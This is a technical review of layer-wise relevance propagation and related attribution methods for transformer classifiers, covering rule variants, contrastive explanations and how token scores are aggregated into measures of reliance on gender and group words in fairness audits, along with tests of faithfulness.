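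| Method | she | the | graduated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 1.05 | 0 | 0.23 | 1.28 |
| CP-LRP | 0.82 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
| AttnLRP | 0.47 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| Shapley value | 0.69 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| Set to zero | 0.82 | 0 | 0.27 | 1.10 |

CP-LRP's relevance scores sum to the output, but it assigns no relevance to "graduated". AttnLRP assigns the word some relevance but loses 0.30 of the output. Gradient×Input comes closest to the Shapley ratio of 5 between "she" and "graduated", with a ratio of 4.6 compared with 8.3 for AttnLRP. A single small attention head proves little about real models, but this example shows that a method can violate conservation and still produce sensible relative scores for the words.

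### What happens to the relevance that softmax loses

The rule can lose all the relevance it receives. For example, two attention scores of 1 give weights of ½ each. If each weight receives a relevance of 1, the rule assigns each score a relevance of 1 × (1 − ½ × 2) = 0, so both units are lost.

Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing relevance to the constant bⱼ. Here the linear part is zero and bⱼ is ½, the entire attention weight, so bⱼ receives all the relevance. They regard this relevance as "preserved, rather than lost", because Bach and colleagues had already treated biases as extra neurons that can hold relevance. They also point out that softmax gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N when all the inputs are zero, as if it had a built-in bias.

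When the matching scores are equal, it makes sense for the constant to absorb nearly all the relevance, because the head weights the tokens equally and the scores explain nothing about the output. This is harder to defend when a head puts nearly all its attention on one token. The gradient of softmax then approaches zero and the constant again absorbs nearly all the relevance, even though the matching score is what caused the head to attend to that token. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge the vanishing gradient and reply that the value still receives its half of the relevance. Relevance therefore continues to propagate, but the choice of token goes unexplained, much as in CP-LRP.

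The rule can also create relevance. If the matching scores are (1, 0) and the incoming relevance is (1, −1), the rule returns (1, 0), so total relevance rises from 0 to 1. This can happen when one attended word supports the class and another counts against it. The constant then "absorbs" −1, so a low total of absorbed relevance may be the result of large positive and negative amounts cancelling out.

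Enforcing conservation would be worse, because the two earlier ways of doing so can produce extremely large relevance values. One divides the constant equally among the inputs, and the other passes relevance straight through softmax. Both can assign relevance to a matching score of zero, and the next rule then divides by a number close to zero. Achtibat and colleagues tested both on the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 language model, using a passage and a question about the height climbers reached on Mount Everest in 1922. Relevance values reached about ±10¹⁵, and the heat maps looked like noise. With AttnLRP and CP-LRP, the values stayed between −4 and 4. AttnLRP gave the correct part of the passage the highest relevance, while CP-LRP assigned much of the relevance to the start-of-text marker.

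### Feed-forward blocks

LRP should pass relevance through the GELU functions in BERT's feed-forward blocks unchanged. According to Arras and colleagues, however, the early code for CP-LRP skipped this step and used special rules only inside the attention blocks. This matches the description by Ali and colleagues, who used ordinary Gradient×Input for every layer other than attention and normalisation. Their benchmark therefore tested a hybrid of LRP and Gradient×Input. The GELU example in the previous section showed that the two treatments can differ by almost 30 per cent at a single neuron, and such differences can build up or cancel across the many layers of a deep model.

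Newer language models contain gates, which need an additional rule. A feed-forward block in LLaMA 2 computes two vectors from its input, applies the SiLU activation function to one and multiplies the two element by element. Ali and colleagues had no rule for this, so Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP in the same spirit by treating the SiLU output as a constant. AttnLRP instead gives each factor half of the relevance. Mixtral 8x7b adds a further complication because each layer contains several feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that weights them with softmax.

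ALTI-Logit, a competing method in Arras and colleagues' comparison, freezes the attention weights and the normalisation factor as CP-LRP does, but does not propagate relevance back through feed-forward blocks. It credits each feed-forward block with its own contribution to the logit, so part of the score is assigned to blocks rather than words. This is a drawback for a bias audit, because a block may be adding evidence for "nurse" only in response to information from an earlier layer that the subject is a "she".

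### Reported results for AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues compared the rules by replacing token embeddings with zeros, once from the most relevant token down and once from the least relevant up. They plotted the model's output for each order and measured the area between the two curves, where a larger area means a better rule. They used LLaMA 2 to classify IMDB reviews and to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles. For two other models they used SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages, and counted how often the most relevant token lay inside the correct answer.

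They then started from CP-LRP and switched to AttnLRP's rules one type of layer at a time:

| Rules | LLaMA 2, IMDB | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, SQuAD | Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP throughout | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| AttnLRP in attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| … and in gated feed-forward blocks | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 | – |
| … and in the router | – | – | 0.96 | – |

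About half of the improvement on LLaMA 2 comes from the gates, and more than half of the improvement on Mixtral comes from the gates and the router together. BERT and RoBERTa have neither gates nor a router. Flan-T5-XL is the closest match to them in this table, and its gain is four points. AttnLRP's advantage over CP-LRP may therefore be much smaller for the classifiers in most fairness studies than in the headline results.

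The question-answering figures also measure plausibility more than faithfulness. A method scores well if it highlights the answer, but Achtibat and colleagues concede that a model may use other parts of the passage. Another method, which combines attention maps with gradients, matched AttnLRP's 0.94 on Flan-T5-XL and reached 0.91 on Mixtral. It did less well on LLaMA 2, scoring 1.61 on the reviews and 9.79 on Wikipedia.

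Plain Gradient×Input did very badly on LLaMA 2, scoring 0.12 on IMDB against −0.01 for a random order. That was about 8 per cent of CP-LRP's improvement over a random order, compared with 93 per cent in Ali and colleagues' smaller model on the same dataset. The two tests are not identical, but a gap this large makes it risky to assume that an attribution method that worked on a small classifier will work on a large language model. Achtibat and colleagues blame the poor result on noisy gradients in models with many layers.

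### A test with a known answer

Deletion tests feed the model damaged text, and its reaction to gaps may be a poor guide to how it handles normal sentences. Arras and colleagues instead chose a task in which grammar indicates the right answer. A verb must agree with its subject, so they explained the difference between the model's logits for two forms of a verb, such as "is" and "are", and measured, among other things, the fraction of positive relevance on the subject. They took sentences from real text, whereas earlier benchmarks often used short templates. They compared CP-LRP, AttnLRP, ALTI-Logit, plain gradients and Gradient×Input on BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3, but omitted ALTI-Logit on BERT because it would have needed a substantial redesign.

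This design is weak because it assumes that the model uses the subject to choose the verb form. A model that used another nearby noun instead would often be right by luck, and a faithful explanation of it would get a low score. The problem is worse in a gender audit, because the auditor is trying to find out whether the classifier uses the pronoun.

### DynamicLRP: rules for operations

Most LRP software attaches its rules to modules, such as a whole attention block, so every new architecture needs new code. Lee and Millan Arias (2025) report in *Always Keep Your Promises* that the toolbox for AttnLRP supported only a short list of model families, including BERT, GPT-2, LLaMA and Qwen, and needed a modified copy of each. Their alternative, DynamicLRP, works on the computation graph, the record of elementary operations that a library keeps to calculate gradients. It has rules for 47 operations,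 such as addition, matrix multiplication and softmax, and needs no changes to the model.

The main technical obstacle is that LRP needs an operation's inputs to divide its relevance, but the library stores only the values needed to compute the gradient. It stores nothing for an addition, since the gradient is 1 whatever the inputs were. DynamicLRP therefore creates a placeholder, which Lee and Millan Arias call a promise. It then continues through the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute the missing inputs, completes the postponed division and carries the result forward.

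DynamicLRP had rules for 99.92 per cent of 31,465 graph nodes across 15 architectures. On SQuAD v2, its highest-scoring token matched the answer in 93.70 per cent of cases for RoBERTa-large and 95.06 per cent for Flan-T5-large. The RoBERTa result is useful for fairness work, which often uses that model, but finding an answer in a passage is a different task from classifying a text.

The rule that Lee and Millan Arias propose for additions needs care. For c = a + b, it divides relevance by absolute size:

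Rₐ = R_c · |a| / (|a| + |b|)

Suppose the old vector contributes 3 to a sum and the new vector −2, and the sum carries a relevance of 1. The basic rule gives them 3 and −2, while this rule gives 0.6 and 0.4. Bach and colleagues gave much the same division as their example of a meaningless rule. Transformers add vectors around every attention and feed-forward block, so a pronoun that lowers the score for "surgeon" could receive positive relevance. An auditor who cares about the sign should check how the software handles additions.

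### Choices an audit should report

"We computed LRP" leaves most of the method open. A reader who wants to reproduce or compare the scores needs to know:

- Which score the audit explains, a single logit or a difference between two. Ali and colleagues used a difference when they examined names in a sentiment classifier.
- Whether the attention weights are constants. If they are, a low score for a sensitive token does not exclude an effect on where the model looks.
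- How relevance passes through activation functions, gates and additions, and which rule and stabiliser the linear layers use.
- Where in the model the token scores are read. BERT adds a position vector to each word vector before the first layer, and Ali and colleagues computed relevance for the sum of the two. A score for the word vector alone will differ.
- Which software and version produced the scores, since the early code for CP-LRP left out a step that later code includes.
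- How much of the logit the token scores add up to, and whether percentages refer to that sum or to the logit. In the example with "graduated", AttnLRP gives "she" 89 per cent of the relevance that reaches the words, but only 57 per cent of the output.

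## From token relevance to a measure of reliance on group terms

LRP scores every token in every text, but an auditor usually wants a single figure, such as how heavily a classifier's "nurse" predictions rely on gender words. Combining the scores into that figure takes several decisions, and some of them can change which texts or groups look worst affected.

### Which output to explain

According to *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022), most earlier studies explained the score of the predicted class. The paper also considers explaining the loss for the correct label. The choice matters when the model is wrong. If a classifier labels a male nurse a surgeon, explaining the predicted class shows what supported "surgeon", while explaining the correct label shows what counted against "nurse".

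Contrastive relevance answers a narrower question: why "nurse" rather than "surgeon"? It starts from the difference between the two logits and needs no new backward rules. Every LRP rule multiplies incoming relevance by factors that depend only on the weights and the forward pass. For a fixed forward pass, LRP is therefore linear in the starting relevance, and an auditor can subtract one set of token scores from the other:

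Rᵢ(nurse − surgeon) = Rᵢ(nurse) − Rᵢ(surgeon)

If "she" scores +1.2 for nurse and −0.8 for surgeon, its contrastive score is 1.2 − (−0.8) = 2.0. The score for nurse alone leaves out the evidence against surgeon. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses the same subtraction for ALTI-Logit.

The result depends on the alternative class, called the foil. If "she" also scores +1.0 for psychologist, its contrastive score against that class is only 0.2, so an audit should name the foil.

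Contrastive scores can be read as changes in log-odds, because the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the classes. A contribution of 2.0 multiplies the odds of nurse over surgeon by e², or about 7.4. Deleting the word may have a different effect, as in the three-word network. Small differences need caution, and *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* analyses only cases where the logits differ by more than 1, partly because changing a model's numerical precision can shift them by about 0.5.

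Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) introduced contrastive LRP for image classifiers in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*. They had found that LRP heatmaps for different classes were almost identical under rules that favour positive contributions. Their version replaces negative differences with zero. In a text audit, this would hide cases where "he" counts against "nurse", so the plain difference is more useful.

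### How much the contrast changes

Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, compared contrastive and ordinary explanations. They fine-tuned nine models (RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, each in three sizes) and used three attribution methods: LRP, Gradient×Input and the gradient norm, which measures the gradient's size but not its sign. Their version of LRP was CP-LRP with an added rule for the activation functions.

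Two of the four datasets, SST-2 and DynaSent, concern sentiment. The third contains 10,000 *Bias in Bios* biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians. The fourth contains 10,000 Wikipedia abstracts about animals, sorted into eight biological classes.

On the sentiment datasets, contrastive and ordinary LRP scores for RoBERTa-base correlated above 0.99. Eberle and colleagues suggest that with two classes, ordinary LRP already explains one class against the other. A more specific reason is that the usual training loss pushes the two logits in opposite directions by equal amounts. Each logit becomes nearly the negative of the other, so the contrastive score is about twice the ordinary one. An audit of a toxic/non-toxic classifier with two outputs would therefore gain little from using contrastive scores.

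With more classes, the results depended on the model. The table gives the rank correlation between contrastive and ordinary scores. Eberle and colleagues do not state which attribution method produced these figures.

| Model | Biographies: small | Base | Large | Animals: small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
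| T5 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.54 |

T5 generates its label as a word from its whole vocabulary, so its logit for "nurse" may include a large component that the logits for all other words share. The subtraction removes this component.

Contrastive and non-contrastive explanations can have a correlation of 0.9 across a whole biography and still assign very different relevance to one pronoun. In a hand-picked biography of a nurse, the most relevant word for RoBERTa-large changed from "worked" to "abortion" under the contrastive explanation. For RoBERTa with LRP, the two kinds of explanation also diverged more when the two most probable classes were close in probability. A change of pronoun is most likely to flip these borderline predictions, so using a contrastive explanation may matter more in a fairness audit than the average correlations suggest.

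### What people mark as reasons

Eberle and colleagues also collected human rationales for 100 of the medical biographies and released them with the data as Medical BIOS. In one setting, annotators marked the words that explained why a person was described as, say, a surgeon. In the other, they marked the words that explained why the person was a surgeon rather than a dentist. Three people annotated each biography in each setting, and a word counted as part of the rationale if most of them marked it.

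The average rationale shrank from 8 words to 4 in the contrastive setting. For one surgeon, annotators marked "medical degree" and "Otolaryngology" in the ordinary setting but not in the contrastive one. The instructions may explain part of the drop, because annotators were instructed to mark all the relevant words in both settings, but in the contrastive setting they were also instructed to leave out words that pointed to the other occupation.

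Agreement between the two settings, measured by Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance), ranged from 0.40 to 0.73 across occupations. It was lowest for physicians, whose biographies often lack distinctive keywords, and highest for dentists. Annotators within a setting agreed with each other to a similar degree.

To compare the human rationales with the models, Eberle and colleagues applied LRP to the base versions. For each biography, they took as many of the model's top-scoring words as people had marked. Over all five occupations, contrastive and ordinary explanations agreed with the human rationales about equally well, with differences of at most 0.06. This counts against the idea that contrastive explanations are more plausible to people, but it does not test whether they are more faithful to the model.

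### Joining subwords into words

When the tokeniser split a word, Eberle and colleagues gave the whole word the highest score among its pieces, and *Learning to Explain* (2026) does the same. This method, called max-pooling, breaks conservation because it drops the relevance of every other piece.

Suppose one first name is a single token with a relevance of 0.9, and another is split into three pieces with 0.3 each. LRP assigns both names the same share of the logit, but max-pooling scores them 0.9 and 0.3. Averaging gives the same misleading scores. Max-pooling also gives a word whose pieces score −0.8 and −0.1 a score of −0.1, which omits most of the evidence against the class.

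Max-pooling could therefore create an apparent difference between demographic groups. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) collected 5,748 first names from US voter files and found that BERT's tokeniser was more likely to keep White names and male names whole. If every name had the same total relevance, max-pooling would tend to give these names higher scores. The size of the effect would vary by model because BERT keeps "Nancy" whole but RoBERTa and GPT-2 split it.

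Summing the subword scores avoids the problem. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) does this for a related method based on Shapley values, to keep the scores additive. But summing does not remove real differences in how a model treats long and short names. An and Rudinger found that models behaved differently towards names with different numbers of tokens even when race and gender were the same.

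The choice between taking the maximum and the sum of token scores does not always matter. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) reports similar trends from both when combining them into one score for each example in a prompt, but it does not compare groups whose names differ in length.

### Choosing the sensitive words

Wang and colleagues took their word lists for race, gender and religion from earlier work, which included 222 words for each gender. They kept only comments that mentioned a single group and excluded those with slurs or other derogatory group terms, because such words can be fair evidence that a comment is toxic.

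No list covers every word that marks a group. To test how much this matters, Wang and colleagues reduced the gender list to five pronouns but still measured unfairness with the full list. Their results on detecting and reducing bias barely changed. Gender may be an easy case, though, because English has a few very common gendered pronouns and nothing comparable for race or religion.

A list can also be biased. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues, 2022) re-examined an argument by Antoniak and Mimno that researchers should check where such lists come from before using them to measure bias. For example, a list that pairs "girl" with "man" mixes gender with age, so a difference in relevance between those two words would not show whether the model had responded to gender or age.

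### Keeping the sign

An auditor can use absolute relevance scores to tell whether gender mattered at all, but needs the sign to tell the direction of the effect. In Brandl and colleagues' skewed classifier, "she" and "he" had equal absolute scores for "nurse" but opposite effects.

The sign can disappear earlier, when the scores for a token's embedding dimensions are combined into one number. The L2 norm squares the scores, adds them and takes the square root of the sum. For the example token with scores of 0.9, −0.5 and 0.2, it gives about 1.05. Like a sum of absolute values, it discards the sign, and the resulting token scores do not add up to the total relevance. Wang and colleagues still found that it flagged biased predictions better than a signed mean did.

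Arras and colleagues' grammar test suggests that a positive score is weak evidence that a model relied on a word, particularly when the score is small. On the base version of BERT, AttnLRP placed the verb's subject among the two highest-scoring tokens in 77.5 per cent of sentences, compared with 8 per cent for random scores. But when the researchers counted every token with a positive score as relevant and the rest as irrelevant, only 37.6 per cent of tokens were classified correctly, worse than the 50 per cent from random scores. Many words outside the subject evidently had positive scores. This result does not show that the signs of large scores are wrong.

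### Combining several sensitive tokens

Wang and colleagues reduce each text to the sensitive token with the largest absolute score. Let S be the positions of the sensitive tokens in text x, and let aⱼ be the attribution of token j for class c:

reliance(x, c) = aⱼ*, where j* = argmax |aⱼ| over j in S

The measure takes the relevance score with the largest absolute value among the sensitive tokens and keeps its sign. If the sensitive tokens score 0.3 and −0.5, the reliance is −0.5. Keeping the sign makes the measure unstable when two scores have opposite signs and almost equal absolute values. With scores of 0.50 and −0.51, the reliance is −0.51, but raising the first score by 0.02 changes the reliance to 0.52.

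Wang and colleagues did not test LRP, but the formula works with relevance scores too. The following invented biographies show how it compares with a sum or a mean:

| Biography | Relevance of gender words for "nurse" | Sum | Mean | Largest absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Each measure puts a different biography first. The sum ranks B highest, the mean C and the largest absolute score A.

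Only the sum preserves conservation, so in B we can say that gender words account for 1.2 of the logit. The sum suits texts that mark gender repeatedly because it adds up every mention, whereas the largest score would be the same for one pronoun with a relevance of 0.2 as for ten. But sums tend to grow with the length of the text, and positive and negative scores cancel.

Wang and colleagues tried both the sum and the mean and got similar results. But their data were online comments, and the choice may matter more for biographies, where pronouns recur throughout.

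### Raw or normalised scores

Dividing each score by the largest absolute score in the text puts all texts on the same scale. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* does this after excluding special tokens such as the start-of-text marker. These tokens often receive so much relevance that every word would look unimportant beside them.

Normalising by the highest relevance score in a text measures each word relative to the strongest one. Suppose "she" has a relevance of 0.5 in two biographies. In the first it is the highest-scoring word, so its normalised score is 1. In the second, "nursing" scores highest at 2.0, so the normalised score of "she" is 0.25, even though "she" contributed equally to both logits. Raw scores preserve that equality. They seem better suited to predicting what happens when someone swaps the pronoun, and Wang and colleagues got their best results with them.

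Dividing by the sum of all the scores is riskier. If the two words in a text have scores of 2.0 and −1.9, the sum is 0.1 and the first word's share is 2,000 per cent.

### Averaging over texts and groups

Signed scores can cancel across texts as well as within them. If "she" scores 0.8 in "nurse" predictions and −0.8 in equally many "surgeon" predictions, its average is zero, even though the model used it every time. Wang and colleagues therefore average absolute reliance over the texts that mention a group:

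mean reliance for group g = (1/n_g) · Σ |reliance(x, ŷ)|

Here n_g is the number of texts that mention group g, and ŷ is the predicted class. They also calculate the difference between groups, both overall and separately for toxic and non-toxic predictions. Finding out whether these averages predict unfair treatment requires separate tests.

Group averages can hide differences between individual words. Ali and colleagues found no consistent difference between male and female names in a film review classifier. But common Western male names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed predictions most strongly towards positive, while "chan" and "castro" were among the names that pushed them most strongly towards negative. Such scores are hard to interpret, since the model may have associated "castro" with the politician and not with a nationality.

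Ranking words by their total scores over a whole collection favours common words, and *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) warns that even "the" can get a high total from noise. *TopEx* (2023) corrects for this by dividing the total of a word's absolute scores by the number of times it appears. A rare word can then rank high because of its scores in very few texts, so the count should be reported with the average.

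Eberle and colleagues used a simpler summary, counting how often gendered words appeared among the five highest-scoring tokens. Such words were most common in explanations for nurses and surgeons, the occupations with the largest gender imbalance in the data. They appeared more often for GPT-2 than for the other models, particularly with LRP. The human rationales contained no gendered words. Max-pooling may have inflated the counts, because it discards the relevance of all but one piece of longer medical terms, while pronouns are usually single tokens.

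### What a reliance score cannot decide

A high score does not show that the model was wrong to use the word. Wang and colleagues define hate speech as language that attacks protected or identifiable social groups. Under that definition, a classifier needs the word "Muslims" to distinguish an attack on Muslims from an attack on a football team. If replacing "Muslims" with "Christians" would not change the classifier's output, reliance is high but individual unfairness is zero. Some tasks require different answers for different names. An and Rudinger point out that a question about Adam Smith's year of birth should not get the same answer as one about Bessie Smith's.

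A low score does not show that the model ignored the group. If the list contains only pronouns, a classifier that infers gender from "husband" can have a reliance of zero.

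## Where relevance scores differ from what the model depends on

Even with a complete word list, a relevance score can be an inaccurate measure of how much a classifier depends on a word. Some errors come from the propagation rules, and others affect every method that gives each word a single score. The tests for these errors also have faults.

### Equal functions with unequal scores

You and colleagues show that AttnLRP's relevance scores can depend on the order in which a network multiplies its inputs, because the method gives each factor of a product half of the relevance. Suppose a network multiplies the inputs 2, 3 and 4 and outputs 24. If it computes (2 × 3) × 4, the input 4 gets 12 and the intermediate product gets 12, which is then split into 6 each for the inputs 2 and 3. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the input 2 gets 12 and the other two get 6 each.

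| Method | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| AttnLRP, 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Shapley value | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Gradient×Input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Set to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

If the first input stood for "she", an auditor would report that gender accounts for 25 per cent of the score in one network and 50 per cent in the other, although both give the same output for every text.

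This violates implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same explanation. Earlier work showed that LRP violates it when two equivalent networks arrange their ReLU functions differently. The Shapley values also add up to 24, so conservation does not cause the violation. AttnLRP would produce the Shapley values if the software multiplied all three inputs in one step.

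You and colleagues also tested the effect in trained networks that classified handwritten digits. They left softmax out of the attention so that they could compute it as either (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV) with the same weights and the same result. AttnLRP's scores for the two orders correlated at 0.79 with each other, but close to zero with leave-one-out (0.07 and −0.07). Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients on a path from a baseline input to the real one, gave identical scores for both orders, but these correlated at −0.37 with leave-one-out, so a method can be invariant to the order of computation and still be unfaithful.

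Standard attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, which rules out this regrouping, so the size of the effect in BERT is unknown. The order of operations stays the same within one model and one toolbox, so the problem is unlikely to explain why one biography gets a higher gender score than another. It is a bigger problem for comparisons between models, such as "model A relies on gender twice as much as model B". You et al. suggest merging the operations in an attention block before propagating relevance, as researchers already do for some layers of image networks, but leave this to future work.

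### How well the two variants match leave-one-out

In their main experiment, You and colleagues tested two BERT classifiers of film reviews, one fine-tuned on the short excerpts in SST and the other on the longer IMDB reviews. They masked each token in turn to compute leave-one-out scores from the predicted class's logit, then correlated these scores with the attributions for the same text. They also measured the area between the deletion curves for the two orders of removal; a larger area is better.

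| Method | SST, correlation | SST, area | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

(Attention Rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers.)

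CP-LRP, which treats attention weights as constants, agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP on SST but only marginally better on IMDB. You et al. suggest that longer reviews contain more correlated words. Even a correlation of 0.52 is modest, and at 0.26 a word's relevance is a poor guide to the effect of removing it. You et al. also divided each text's scores by their sum, which reverses every sign if the sum is negative and may have distorted these averages.

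You et al. then replaced AttnLRP's treatment of attention with CP-LRP's in only some layers. On SST, changing layer 10 alone raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.32, the largest gain from any single layer. Changing the first five layers raised it to 0.26, and changing the first ten raised it to 0.50. Changing only the last six gave the best result, 0.55, which was higher than the result from changing all twelve. They conclude that AttnLRP's errors are concentrated in the middle and later layers. This conclusion fits the SST results better than the IMDB results. On IMDB, changing the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and the best result, 0.30, came from changing the first seven, eight or nine.

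They blame the softmax rule, which relies on the slope of softmax at the current matching scores. If two tokens each have a matching score of 5, each gets an attention weight of ½. Based on the slope at that point, lowering one score to zero would cut that token's weight by 1.25, more than the whole weight, but the actual cut is 0.49. However, CP-LRP also sends all the relevance to the value vectors instead of half, so comparing the two variants does not isolate the effect of the softmax rule.

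### Why the yardsticks disagree

Deletion curves can detect redundant words that leave-one-out misses, such as "she" and "her" in the earlier example, where the pair adds 0.7 to the score. Suppose that "nursing" adds another 0.2 and "patient" 0.1:

| Attribution | she | her | nursing | patient | Fall in logit without the top two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
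| Shapley value | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The Shapley values do far better on the deletion test, but their correlation with leave-one-out scores is −0.71. Anyone who treated leave-one-out as ground truth would therefore reject the Shapley values, even though they identified the pronouns.

Something similar may have happened in the BERT experiment. On IMDB, leave-one-out got less than half the area of either LRP variant, but You and colleagues removed tokens there in blocks of 16, which puts scores for single tokens at a disadvantage. On SST, AttnLRP was best at finding the words that the prediction most depended on. Removing the most relevant tokens first left an average score of 0.05 with AttnLRP's ranking, 0.22 with CP-LRP's and 0.33 with leave-one-out's, where lower is better. Leave-one-out was best at finding words that the prediction could do without. Removing the least relevant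 tokens first left an average score of 1.11 with its ranking, 1.00 with CP-LRP's and 0.88 with AttnLRP's, where higher is better.

You et al. write that CP-LRP lags behind AttnLRP on insertion and deletion tests. Their figures show this only on SST, where the gap is 0.04, and I would not put much weight on it. Using CP-LRP's treatment in every layer except the first gave an area of 0.98, so the choice of rule in one layer mattered far more. The LLaMA 2 results from Achtibat et al. are stronger evidence for AttnLRP, but they apply less to BERT, which has no gates.

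The grammar test by Arras and colleagues does not settle the matter either. They counted how often a verb's subject was among the two most relevant tokens:

| Model | AttnLRP | CP-LRP | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 77.5% | 68.8% | 77.5% |
| GPT-2 small | 70.5% | 73.8% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 88.4% | 69.0% | 28.3% |

The best method varied between model families, and the researchers who found this could not explain why. An auditor therefore has no general reason to trust one variant over the other, and a claim that a model relies on gender is safer if both support it. The auditor should also specify whether the claim concerns one pronoun or all of them, because a classifier can depend heavily on gender but hardly at all on any single "she".

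### Rules that respond weakly to later layers

An explanation of a trained model should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One replaces the model's weights with random numbers, starting from the output layer, and compares the explanations before and after. The other trains a second model on shuffled labels and compares its explanations with those of the original.

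Plain gradients passed the randomization test. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU during the backward pass, failed because its heat maps barely changed however many layers were randomized. Gradient×Input had mixed results. Its heat maps still looked like the original image, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar, but the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. An audit that uses only absolute scores may therefore lose the part of the score that depends most on training.

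*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) tested LRP itself, which Adebayo and colleagues had not done, and found that several of its rules fail. The reason it gives applies to rules that pass on only positive shares of relevance. In a network with two neurons per layer, for example, each neuron might pass 70 per cent of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 30 per cent to the other. The explanation of "nurse" starts with one unit of relevance at the first neuron, and that of "surgeon" with one unit at the second. One layer down, they are (0.70, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.70). Five layers down, they are (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505), so the two classes have almost the same explanation.

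Negative shares prevent this. If each neuron passes 1.5 units to the neuron below and −0.5 to the other, the shares still add up to 1, but the gap between the two explanations doubles at every layer. (The same growth helps to explain why signed rules can be noisy.)

Sixt and colleagues proved more generally that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The later layers, including the one that decides the class, can then change only the scale of the heat map. To measure this, they started from two random relevance vectors and compared the results at the lower layers. For the positive-only rule and most versions that weight positive contributions more heavily, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. For a photograph of a cat and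 a dog, the positive-only rule gave nearly identical explanations for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

The basic rule did not converge, and Sixt and colleagues class it with the gradient methods. This matters for text, where researchers mostly use the basic rule or the closely related epsilon rule.

Researchers have tried to fix this problem by comparing relevance scores across classes. Sixt and colleagues say that contrastive subtraction does not remove the problem, because it subtracts two nearly identical maps and leaves the propagation unchanged. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) makes the labels compete for each feature and sets irrelevant features to zero. With this change, both Gradient×Input and LRP passed the randomisation tests.

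Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to the tests themselves. In their experiments, Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did badly on randomisation but clearly beat gradient methods when they covered parts of the image with blurred patches. They give several reasons:

- Pure noise gets an excellent score. The tests reward low similarity between two heat maps, and two unrelated random maps have almost none.
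- Randomising the top of a network leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no layer above can make the grass relevant.
- Skip connections carry information around the random layer. After Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of an image network, its logits still correlated with the original ones, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar too.
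- Neurons with large activations tend to contribute heavily to the output even when the weights above them are random.

The third point probably applies to transformers, which also have skip connections. Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should change when a model's parameters change. They want researchers to use randomisation to check whether explanations change at all, not to rank methods by how much they change.

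This answers only part of the criticism. Sixt and colleagues compared two classes using an intact trained network, so objections to randomising the network do not explain why the cat and dog classes got the same heat map. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that such methods show which input information the model used, rather than scoring the inputs. If so, an auditor cannot use them to measure how strongly "she" supported "nurse".

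| Study | Models | LRP rules tested |
|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues | Inception v3 and smaller image networks | None |
| Sixt and colleagues | VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer image network | Basic, positive-only, other mixtures of positive and negative contributions |
| Binder and colleagues | ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, with examples from VGG-16 and ResNet-34 | Several, including gamma and combinations with the epsilon rule |

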